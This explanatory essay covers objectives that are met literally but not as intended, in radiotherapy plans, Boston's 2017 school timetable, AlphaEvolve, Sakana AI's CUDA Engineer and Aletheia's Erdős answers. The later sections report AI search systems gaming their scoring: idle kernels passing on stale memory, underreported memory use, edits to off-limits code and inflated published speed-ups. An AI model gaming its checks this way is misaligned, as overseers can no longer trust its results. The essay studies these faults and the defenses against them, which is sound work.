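Physicists catch errors best when two written numbers should match. A plan based on the wrong scan can be internally consistent, and every physicist who reviewed the chart with this error missed it. Only a few reviewed it, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39 percent. The scaling error fits this explanation less well, because it also shows up as a number, yet physicists caught it three times as often when a checklist directed them to it.

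The planted faults in these studies are mistakes in what people or the software entered. None is a case of dose dumping, so the detection rates are only indirect evidence about extreme answers from a search. With dose dumping, reviewers have an advantage over a driver reading a route, because the software displays the calculated dose over the whole scan, including tissue that is not in the objective. The guideline also recommends that the plan report show where the dose is highest. A spot at 129 percent of the prescription should therefore be easy to find, but an average of 31 Gy in the lining of the mouth does not stand out in the same way, and patients received that dose.

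Specialists can review these plans largely because the subject is narrow. Every plan describes a dose of radiation in a human body, a second program can recalculate that dose, and specialists know from experience roughly how much each organ tolerates. Even so, *Strategies for effective physics plan and chart review in radiation therapy* (Ford, Conroy and colleagues, 2020), a report by a task group of the physicists' association, lists 112 high-risk ways for things to go wrong before the initial review of an ordinary X-ray or electron plan. In *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues write that trainee oncologists report gaps in how they learn to judge plans, so the team developed ways to make realistic flawed plans for them to practice on.

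Having to sign a plan gives a particular person a reason to review it carefully, and the physicians in McIntosh's study chose differently when the choice affected their own patients. But someone who signs can still miss a problem they never thought to check for. The two physicists who ignored margins were reviewing the plans as they normally would.

Spreading treatment over many sessions limits the damage when a fault gets through. In an incident that *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (2026) uses for teaching, a mistake in outlining the target would have given part of a patient's liver 10 Gy over a complete session, the same dose as the tumor. Staff noticed during treatment, and because the liver was not close to the real target, later sessions needed no change to protect it.

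After the margin test, Court and colleagues asked the participants what would work better. The participants' first choice was to fill in each hospital's standard margins automatically, so that people would rarely need to type them. Their second was a warning when someone changes the margins. MD Anderson is making both changes. Checklists, software that verifies the margins, and better training ranked lower, and warnings in the user guide ranked last. In the earlier checklist trials, only 60 percent of the physicists and 29 percent of the trainees had gone through all the training material.

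## Boston's school timetable: a plan that officials accepted and parents rejected

In December 2017 Boston's school district published a computed timetable that would have changed the hours of about 105 of its 125 schools at once. Officials had judged it mainly by district-wide totals, whereas specialists who review a radiotherapy plan can see the whole plan for their one patient. Families looked up the new hours for their own schools and objected, and the superintendent withdrew the plan fifteen days after its publication.

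### What the city wanted

In 1990 Boston divided its public schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the city never enforced this. By 2017, 74 percent of high school students started before 8:00, which is too early for teenagers to get enough sleep, and poorer students were the most likely to start before 7:30. A third of elementary school students finished after 4:00, and some walked home in the dark. Busing took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget.

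In 2016 the district began asking families and staff what they wanted, and it settled on four main aims, which it wanted to achieve equitably. More high school students should start after 8:00, fewer elementary students should finish after 4:00, schools with many special-needs students should get priority, and savings on buses should go to classrooms. *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, an article by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that administrators told the School Committee, the district's governing board, that these aims had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

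In the spring of 2017 the district held a contest for software to plan bus routes and school hours. An MIT team of professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won.

### The bus routes

The routes came first, and the district adopted them that fall. The software assigned children to stops, joined the stops into trips, and joined the trips into a day's work for each bus. For each school it computed several sets of routes, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides, which leave a bus time to reach another school. It then chose the combination that needed the fewest buses across the city.

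The old handmade routes used 650 buses and the computed ones needed 530, a cut of 18 percent. To ease the transition, the district removed only 50 buses. That still saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

The routing model also protected children individually by giving each one a list of acceptable stops and limiting the length of every ride. For a child who needed door-to-door pickup, the list contained only the home. The search could lengthen a child's ride to save a bus, but only up to the limit. People continued to manage the routes, and Delarue said in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) that software could not replace the route managers who deal with drivers, principals and parents.

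In 2023, a school district in Louisville, Kentucky, used a company's AI system to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600 in one year, and the result was reportedly a "transportation disaster" (*AI bus route fail*, 2023). According to the post, AI was probably not to blame, since cutting so many routes at once would have caused trouble anyway. Boston had been more cautious. Its software proposed a cut of the same proportion, but the district chose to make less than half of it.

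### How one school's hours depend on another's

School hours are harder to change because schools share buses. Suppose twelve schools each need one bus trip, and each bus can serve another school an hour later. If four schools start at each of 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, four buses can serve all twelve. If one school moves from 7:30 to 8:30, five schools need a bus at 8:30, and the city has to pay for a fifth bus unless another school leaves that slot. A city that moves its high schools out of the early slot without buying buses must therefore move other schools into it.

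Bertsimas and colleagues gave each possible timetable a total cost, which the software tried to make as small as possible:

total cost = *w*₁ × (bus cost) + *w*₂ × (early high school starts) + *w*₃ × (late elementary finishes) + …

The weights *w* express officials' priorities, like the weights on organs in a radiotherapy plan. The basic constraint is that every school gets exactly one start time from an allowed list. The team also added rules, such as one that kept large neighboring high schools from letting out at the same time and crowding the same transit stops.

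Computing full bus routes for every candidate timetable would have taken far too long, so the team used a proxy for the bus cost. The proxy raised a timetable's score for each pair of trips that one bus could do with little waiting. It had the same kind of flaw as Dantzig's fullness score. It favored timetables with too few early and late schools, and those timetables needed more buses.

If the twelve schools are split four to a slot, there are 4 × 4 early–middle pairs and 4 × 4 middle–late pairs, 32 in all. With three early, six in the middle and three late, there are 36. The proxy scores the second timetable higher, although it needs six buses and the first needs four. The team corrected this by adding a term that rewards spreading out the start times. They could find the flaw because they could work out real routes for a timetable and count the buses, but they had no comparable way to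 calculate how a timetable would affect a family's day.

The software searches by changing the hours of one or a few schools at a time, keeping any improvement, and repeating. In tests on artificial districts, it did best when the team ran it from several random starting timetables. A person revising school hours by hand would begin with the current ones and leave most of them alone. A search that starts from a random timetable has nothing to keep a school near its present hours unless the objective includes a penalty for changing them.

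### The timetable

Bertsimas and colleagues list limits on change among the options they explored with the district, but the district's chosen aims did not include any. Those aims were mostly counts of students on the wrong side of a cutoff. An elementary school that finished at 4:10 stopped counting as late whether its finish moved to 3:55 or to 1:55.

| Measure | Old timetable | Proposed timetable | Among the district's aims? |
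|---|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8:00 | 74% | 6% | Yes |
| Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | 33% | 15% | Yes |
| Students starting between 8:00 and 9:00 | 39% of white students | About 54% of each major racial group | Yes |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 | 6 | 29 | No |
| Schools moving by two hours or more | – | 22 | No |

The figures by race come from the second part of Goodman's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). The count of 7:15 starts comes from Karp's *BPS Parent*, an opinion piece by a pupil's father. The count of two-hour moves comes from WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). Seventeen of the 22 schools would have opened earlier and five later. The median change was an hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps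 Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project for practitioners. Some schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. The Mendell Elementary School would have let out at 1:55 instead of 4:10, and a father there calculated that his five-year-old would spend 11 hours a day at school.

The model's objective included a score for the preferences of schools with many special-education students, but this didn't guarantee that those preferences would be met. The Henderson School teaches children with special medical needs alongside others, and its families overwhelmingly wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30. The timetable moved its start from 8:30 to 7:15. Karp's daughter Lucy, who was three, went there with a walker, a nurse and a feeding tube, and the family needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The published figures don't show which terms outweighed the school's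 preferences, but in a weighted sum enough gains elsewhere can outweigh any loss at one school, whereas a constraint on Henderson's start time would have ruled out the change.

### Fifteen days in December

On December 6 the School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that future timetables should optimize the district's stated criteria. Families received the list of each school's new hours the following evening. By the weekend more than 4,500 people had signed a petition against the new hours, and the total later approached 9,000. About 200 opponents went to the committee's meeting on December 13, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets".

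Michelle Wu, the president of the City Council, proposed that no school's hours change by more than an hour from one year to the next. She also threatened to vote against the schools' budget, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). On December 15 the superintendent, Tommy Chang, called the policy sound but promised more meetings. A week later he canceled the new hours. His letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, said that the plan had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

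### Totals and single cases

The committee approved the criteria a day before families saw the resulting timetable. District staff had compared many scenarios, but in the comparison that Bertsimas and colleagues published, the ratings are district-wide figures, such as the share of students starting early and an average score from a survey of parents and staff. The chosen plan was excellent by those figures, though a two-hour change at one school hardly affects an average over 125 schools.

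Each family checked the plan against only its own case, which it knew in detail, and could tell within a minute that a 7:15 start would not work. Unlike the physicists who check radiation plans, families needed no training to do this. This kind of review is very good at finding harm that the objective left out, because parents think of the babysitter and the night shift without being prompted.

Parents' protests are a poor guide to the plan as a whole. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Bertsimas told K-12 Dive. A parent at Mendell could not see which high school students would sleep longer because Mendell started earlier. The protesters were also unrepresentative. Members of the MIT team noticed that most critics at the committee's meeting came from wealthier parts of the city, and the district's survey had drawn fewer replies from schools with many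 disadvantaged students. Some high school students and their parents celebrated the later starts online, but this had little influence compared with the critics who filled the meeting room.

The district had already held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses. But the Boston Education Justice Alliance, in a statement that the Boston Teachers Union published, pointed out that officials had asked parents about later start times for high schools and never about earlier ones for elementary schools. People had approved of the later start times without being told how they would affect elementary schools, which depended on a calculation that nobody had run yet.

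Wu's office made a spreadsheet of every school's change and counted the large ones. Anyone in the district could easily have sorted the same list before publishing it. Officials did know that some schools would have to shift "by two hours or more", because they had reported it, but they apparently considered this acceptable given the good total.

### The authors' defense and the critics' answer

Martin argued that the choice was never the software's to make. "The algorithm is not able to make a political decision," Martin told Sparks (2019), in *Less Costly, More Equitable Bus Routes Possible, But Lack Political Will*. "It's only able to show many trade-offs." Bertsimas and colleagues argue that no timetable could have pleased everyone. Parents disagreed even within a single school, and each additional point on the survey score could require dozens more buses, so the district had stopped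 trying to maximize the score.

They also stress that the old timetable was unfair, which the figures by race support, and that keeping it was a choice too. Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought that people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole, but he doubted that privileged families would give up good start times voluntarily.

Karp answered that the plan achieved parity by making things worse for everyone, since ten more schools would have started before 7:30 even after counting the high schools that moved later. That was an exaggeration, because the share of students in the popular 8:00 to 9:00 slot rose in every group. The Boston NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights made a stronger objection. They argued that the same change would be harder on parents of color, who more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours. After-school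 care for two children at one YMCA already cost over $700 a month, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

The model's equity measure compared how start times were spread across groups, but not how hard it would be for each group to adjust. The district had acknowledged in its equity statement that change might be especially difficult for poorer families, so this was another known concern missing from the objective.

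### Edge instantiation or a fair optimum

Much of the anger was about a real conflict. With a fixed number of buses, some schools must start early, and if high schools don't, elementary schools will. A better objective would not remove this conflict, and the families who lost out would probably have objected to any version of the plan.

The size of the changes, however, does look like edge instantiation. Suppose the city needs one school fewer at 9:30 and one more at 7:30. It could move one school by two hours, or move one from 9:30 to 8:30 and another from 8:30 to 7:30. Each slot ends up with the same number of schools either way, so if the routes work equally well, a model that ignores the size of changes rates both options equally, even though families at the school moved by two hours would have a strong reason to avoid the first. A penalty that grew steeply with the length of the move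 would have favored the two shorter moves, and Wu's one-hour limit would have required them.

However, officials had considered stability and rejected it, so they hadn't forgotten it. But Chang's letter suggests that they had not pictured what the plan would do without it, which is close to the definition of edge instantiation. How much the omission mattered depends on what the plan would have had to give up for stability. Goodman thought the team might have found a more acceptable plan by re-running the software with more weight on stability, at some loss of equity. Bertsimas and colleagues don't report how many more buses or early high school starts this would have required. If the increase was small, the two-hour moves were mostly an accidental result of how the objective was written.

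When Delarue and Martin later worked on school hours in San Francisco, they changed the procedure more than the mathematics. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, they looked for schedules that were "good enough" instead of the best. They narrowed the options to a few thousand and put them in a spreadsheet where officials could select constraints and see which schedules remained. A new schedule took tens of seconds to compute, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so an official who disliked a result could add a condition and try again. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district adopted new hours for all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff seemed to approve. The comparison with Boston is imperfect, because a state law required later starts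 and the schools were teaching online when the district made the change.

Martin has since tested the same idea with language models. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) used a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools, three start times and 59,049 possible timetables. This time, avoiding change was one of the two main goals. One model played a principal, parent or official with hidden preferences, and another proposed timetables. When the first model had to state everything in a single request, the second proposed the best possible timetable for it 17 percent of the time. When the two could discuss successive proposals, this rose to 65 percent. Even when the simulated people tried to say everything at the start, they left out things that mattered. But each conversation had only one person to satisfy, whereas in Boston a later start for one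 parent's school would have meant a 7:15 start for someone else's.

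## AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer: search that found faults in its own scoring

The MIT team in Boston could check its proxy for bus costs against real routes. A search that tries thousands of candidate answers can't wait for people to check each one, so an automatic verifier scores them. Any fault in the verifier becomes part of the literal question, and the search may find it. In 2025 this happened with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search, and the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve noticed the problem during their experiments, but Sakana AI had already published its results when an outside user noticed.

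### How the search works

Evolutionary program search keeps a collection of programs and improves it by repeated variation and selection. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, introduce it with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. The aim is to draw as many edges as possible among 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four edges. An ordinary search would start with a random graph, add or remove one edge at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve changes programs that produce graphs:

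1. People supply a verifier and a few simple starting programs.
2. A language model reads some of the better-scoring programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes variations on them.
3. The verifier runs each new program and scores the result. In the puzzle, the score is the number of edges minus a penalty for forbidden loops.
4. The higher-scoring programs become the starting material for the next round.

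Asking a language model for a new program takes far more compute than changing one edge of a graph, so the team usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for an answer. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the best object it produced. One request to the model could lead to a search through millions of candidates.

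The language model may have a good idea of what the mathematicians want, but only the verifier's score decides which programs survive. An exploit has to turn up only once, because if it scores high enough, the next round will contain variations on it.

### Sixty-seven problems

The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. One old problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. It also fitted 11 unit cubes into a cube about 2.895 units wide, down from the previous best of about 2.912.

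Other attempts fell well short. For a problem about sequences of plus and minus ones, the longest valid sequence has 1,160 terms, but AlphaEvolve reached 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after the team gave it a hint.

### Where the verifiers leaked

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. They attribute it partly to verifiers that test a condition at only some points when it should hold everywhere, and partly to those that rely on answers from cheap language models.

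AlphaEvolve found a fault in its own scoring on the first problem it was tried on. The problem asks how large the smallest overlap between a function and its shifted copies can be, relative to the square of the function's total area. A proof rules out anything above 0.411. The verifier estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. A tall spike narrower than the gap between samples, for example, can count for far too much or for nothing. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that got an impossibly high score.

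If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. A computer can calculate the overlaps of such functions exactly, without missing spikes between samples. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the previous bounds.

For other problems, the team added safeguards against degenerate shapes. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A program searching for a counterexample can make distances nearly equal by crowding vertices together. The verifier therefore scaled each polygon to a standard size and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, which penalized crowding. In a problem about infinite cylinders that all touch one another, a program could exploit rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly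 parallel, so the team required every contact to fall inside a cube 100 units wide.

### One exploit and its repair

The clearest case concerns triangles in graphs. A graph's edge density is the share of all possible edges that it contains, and its triangle density is the share of all possible triangles. A large graph with an edge density of up to 1/2 can avoid triangles entirely if its points form two equal groups and edges run only between them. Above 1/2, some triangles are unavoidable, and Alexander Razborov had proved the exact minimum triangle density for every edge density. The team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve.

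Each program had to return 100 lists of numbers, each encoding a graph. To make the task harder, the team did not tell AlphaEvolve what the problem was. The verifier calculated the two densities of each graph, plotted the graph as a point, joined neighboring points with straight lines, and scored the program by the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

The mistake was joining the points with straight lines. The true curve is a series of arches that bulge upward, so a line between the two ends of an arch passes below it, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. One arch runs from the graph with two equal groups, which has edge density 1/2 and no triangles, to the graph with three equal groups, which has edge density 2/3 and triangle density 2/9. Halfway along, at edge density 7/12, the line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve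 placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible. The resulting area was smaller than the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible, and the team quickly realized what was wrong.

The new rule uses two facts. Removing edges never creates a triangle, so if one graph has triangle density *t*, the minimum is at most *t* at every lower edge density. Adding edges raises the minimum triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density. From each point, the verifier now drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and it scored the area under all of these lines. The upper boundary of this area is never below the true curve. For the single arch between edge densities 1/2 and 2/3, the areas are as follows.

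| Outline | Area |
|---|---|
| Old rule, with only the graphs at the two ends | 0.0185 |
| True curve | 0.0194 |
| New rule, with only the graphs at the two ends | 0.0288 |
| New rule, with the best graph at 7/12 added | 0.0243 |

Under the old rule, skipping the middle of the arch scored about 5 percent better than a perfect answer. Under the new rule it scores 48 percent worse, and adding good graphs in the middle brings the score down toward the true value. With the new rule, AlphaEvolve converged on the right curve.

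Dantzig's caps on vinegar and bouillon each removed one bad answer. The new triangle rule prevented any arrangement of graphs from scoring better than the true value, so the team did not need to anticipate other ways to exploit the score. This repair was possible because mathematicians could prove a bound that holds for every graph, and nobody has a comparable theorem about diets or school hours.

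### Surprising scores without a known limit

An unexpected score can also be correct. The team believed it knew the complete set of values for which a certain inequality about the roots of polynomials holds, and it ran AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The results suggested that the set was slightly larger. The team examined the polynomials behind them and found that its own analysis had overlooked the condition that the roots must sum to zero. It then proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

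AlphaEvolve's result on a problem about sums and products was harder to interpret. The aim is to find a set of *N* numbers with few distinct sums and few distinct products. The arithmetic is modulo a prime (numbers wrap around when they reach it), and *N* is close to the prime's square root. In the best known constructions, the larger of the two counts grows like *N* to the power 3/2. For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve got slightly below that, and no theorem ruled this out. After an AI system called Deep Think analyzed the algorithm, the mathematicians concluded that the gain came from the small size of the sets and would be negligible for very large ones.

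The verifier correctly measured particular sizes, but the mathematicians cared about the trend as the sizes grow without limit. The difference could not be seen in any score, so it took people who understood the construction to notice it.

### What a sound verifier costs

Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took no more than a few hours, which is short for research mathematics. For a problem related to packing spheres, people only had to write the verifier and the prompt, and the system did the optimization. But Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical and stress that the evaluation needs careful design. AlphaEvolve did much better when its users were experts in the particular problem, and experts are presumably also better at spotting an impossible score.

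The verifier's running time also matters, because the search has to run it again and again. For one problem the team compared a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which the search could exploit, with a slower and more reliable one that used exact fractions. For another, the team checked each candidate at a limited number of points during the search, then rechecked the finished answers at more points. This two-stage check keeps the search fast and catches some exploits at the end, but by then the search may have spent its effort on them.

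A formal proof is the strictest check, but it was available only for easier results. In a three-dimensional problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, Deep Think proved that a construction worked, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that a computer could check completely. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

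### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's system wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run. The system translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used AI library, into kernels and evolved faster versions. A test program compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both.

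Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025, claiming speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reported. According to the company's technical paper, the system sped up 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark by a median of only 1.52 times, though a few operations ran at least 50 times faster.

By February 24, the newsletter Import AI (2025) had reported that someone on Twitter had examined some of the kernels, and that some were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana AI then said that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark. The company had made its testing and timing code more robust and was revising the paper. It wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers."

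The benchmark's developers have since published a list of common exploits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one in which the kernel does nothing. The test program reads the kernel's output from memory that may still hold the correct answer from the reference run, so an idle kernel can pass with an extremely fast time. In another, the model writes a real kernel but never calls it, and uses a simpler ready-made routine instead.

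*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the company's revised account, shows that many of the benchmark's tasks were also flawed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had reported problems with about 40 of them in February 2025. Lange and colleagues removed nearly 90 of the 200 tasks they examined. In some of the removed tasks, the output hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could simply return a fixed number. In others, the PyTorch baseline was needlessly slow.

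They printed two of the kernels that exploited such tasks. One multiplies a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. The baseline performed a full matrix multiplication, which takes a billion multiplications for two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The kernel instead multiplied each row of the table by its one diagonal number, which takes a million, and ran 51 times as fast. Its answer was correct, but a better-written PyTorch version would have used the same shortcut.

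The second kernel ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task was a long calculation that included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list had only one number, so its share was always 1, whatever the earlier steps had produced. The kernel hard-coded the resulting constant. Again the output was correct, but the speed-up doesn't measure how well the system can write the calculation that the task was meant to test.

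| Speed-up over PyTorch | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Headline claim, February 2025 | 10 to 100 times | Common operations |
| Median in the original paper | 1.52 times | 186 of 250 tasks |
| Revised system, average | 3.13 times | All 200 tasks examined |
| Revised system, average | 1.49 times | The same set without the flawed tasks |

The last two rows come from a new run with a revised system, so they do not measure the February kernels, but they show how much a few very large speed-ups can raise an average. The original median was much less sensitive to this, because a few extreme values barely move a median.

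Some of the genuine gains also depended on the input size used in the search. When Lange and colleagues tested evolved kernels on other sizes, two simple kernels lost much of their advantage, while one for a larger block of a neural network kept it. The original benchmark could not have detected this because it tested each task on only one input configuration.

### Who looked, and when

The two teams ran similar searches that exploited similar faults in their scoring, and both admitted it. The mathematicians had written the verifiers themselves and studied the results while they could still change the rules. Sakana AI used a benchmark that others had designed and published its best kernels along with a larger archive. The archive helped the outside user find the fault, but only after the speed-ups had been publicized.

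The exploit the mathematicians faced was also easier to recognize, because they knew from a theorem that the triangle score was impossible. No theorem sets a maximum speed for a kernel, though a result 100 times faster than a professional library should still have prompted someone to read the code. A speed-up is also a ratio, so a slow baseline raises it even when the kernel is unremarkable. Anyone can check an arrangement of 593 spheres by calculating the distances between them, without a baseline or any knowledge of how the search found it.

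Georgiev and colleagues could report only the exploits they noticed, so they may have missed some. But when the final answer is an explicit object, readers can still test it.

### More searches, and more leaks

Program search has continued to produce results. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's internal Astra model with ten results that settled or advanced longstanding problems. The paper also introduces a benchmark of hard discovery problems that uses automatic verifiers without requiring formal proofs, so its scores will be only as reliable as those verifiers.

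The leaks have continued. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for better rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that must discard old items to make room for new ones. Each program had to report how much extra memory it used to track the items. All fifty reported too little, and the evaluator credited them with improvements of 3 to 5.1 percent over the simplest rule. Gains of that size would not look suspicious, and the developers discovered the problem by reading the programs.

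*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that reduce a language model's memory use by discarding the least important stored data. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, the same score as discarding nothing, because the evolved program had left out the step that limits how much data to keep and the evaluator didn't check the amount. In a later run, a program changed code that the developers had marked as off-limits. The search software did not enforce the marks, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The developers discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

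Developers have responded partly by preventing AI agents from changing how their work is scored. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents may edit only the kernel, while the test code, data and reference programs stay fixed. This prevents tampering but would not have prevented the 51-fold speed-up, which came from a slow reference program.

Others add a reviewer. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its own kernels with those in Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest archived kernel listed as correct and checked whether it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. If it did, they rejected it and checked the next fastest, until one passed or none remained. This procedure favors the fastest kernel whose trick the reviewer misses.

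*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that reviews programs during the search. After a candidate passes the evaluation, a separate AI agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars rejected candidates from producing variations, so a program with an inflated score can't take over the population. The reviewer's mistakes matter more here than in a single check at the end, because an exploit it misses can become the parent of many later programs. In Sakana AI's revised system, language models that checked kernels for various kinds of error were right 73 to 82 percent of the time on the examples used to tune them.

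## Seven hundred Erdős problems: correct answers to the wrong question

Some of Sakana AI's fastest kernels gave the right output on badly chosen tasks. Similarly, a mathematical proof can be correct for a problem as written when the problem's author meant something else. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized, and about four-fifths of its correct answers solved the problem as written but not as intended.

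### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions scattered through his papers, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called Aletheia every problem that the site still marked as open. Aletheia's checker, which reads arguments written in ordinary prose, passed 212 answers as possibly correct, and people then graded them.

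| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions among the 13 | 5 |

The other 12 answers were ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant field, so they quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, which specialists then studied.

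Of the 13 useful answers, five pointed to solutions already in print and three repeated solutions that the team later found in print. The other five were new, but three of them settled only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the new answers deserved its own research paper, and compared some to exercises for graduate students.

The slowest work came after the graders had confirmed that a proof was correct, when they had to find out whether somebody had already published it and whether it addressed what Erdős was asking. A valid proof of the wrong statement is internally consistent, so reading it more carefully does not reveal the mistake.

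### Where the other fifty came from

Feng and colleagues call the remaining 50 solutions technically valid but mathematically meaningless. They say the unintended readings often, though not always, made the problems trivial, and they trace the mismatches to several causes.

The most common reason was that Aletheia did not have the definitions on Bloom's site. Mathematicians use some terms in more than one way, and specialists can tell which meaning applies from the context. One of the team's examples is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences of numbers into a third. In additive convolution, the sixth term combines entries whose positions add up to 6, such as the second and fourth. In Dirichlet convolution, it combines entries whose positions multiply to 6, such as the second and third. The same question can be very hard for one kind of convolution and easy for the other.

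In other cases the problem was already misstated when Aletheia received it. Someone had miscopied it or left out a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing, which made the problem too easy. For example, Bloom's site had accurately copied problem 75 from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had stated it wrongly.

### Problem 75: a graph with too many points

A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colors its points need so that no edge joins two points of the same color. An infinite graph may need infinitely many colors, and infinities come in different sizes. The smallest, ℵ₀, is the size of the set of counting numbers, and ℵ₁ is the next size up. A graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ needs more colors than there are counting numbers.

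Problem 75 is about whether such a graph can still look sparse in all its finite parts. An independent set is a group of points with no edges among them. As the site listed the problem, the graph must have chromatic number ℵ₁, and for every ε above zero, any sufficiently large set of *n* points from it must contain an independent set of more than *n*^(1−ε) points. If ε is 0.1 and *n* is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, the independent set must have more than 467 million points.

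Aletheia's answer was yes, and its proof is short because it relies on a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem lets a mathematician choose how quickly the finite parts of a graph must grow before they need more colors. Aletheia chose a very fast rate, under which a part that needs *k* colors must have at least 2 to the power 2^(*k*−3) points. Nine colors would take 2⁶⁴ points, so a part with 2³² points needs at most eight. Points of the same color form an independent set, and if eight colors cover 2³² points, some color covers at least 2²⁹, or 537 million, which is more than the 467 million required. A smaller ε requires a larger set, but the number of colors rises so slowly that a large enough set always works.

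This correctly solved a non-trivial problem, but the team learned only from outside experts that Erdős had meant something else. The missing condition is clearest in a stronger version of the problem, which another internal model solved. That version asks for an independent set containing at least a fixed fraction of every finite part.

The model's construction starts with an ordered line of items. Each point of the graph is a pair of items, and an edge joins two pairs when the later item of one is the earlier item of the other, as with (2, 5) and (5, 9). To find a large independent set in any finite part, we can toss a coin for each item and keep the pairs whose earlier item came up heads and later item tails. No edge can join two of these pairs, since the shared item would have to be both heads and tails. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept, so some outcome of the tosses keeps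 at least a quarter of them.

How many colors the whole graph needs depends on the length of the line. With ℵ₁ items, ℵ₀ colors are enough, which is too few. The model therefore used a line of 2^ℵ₁ items, a larger infinity than ℵ₁, and this pushes the chromatic number up to ℵ₁. (Its proof that this many colors are needed contained an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard but unprovable claim about the sizes of infinite sets.)

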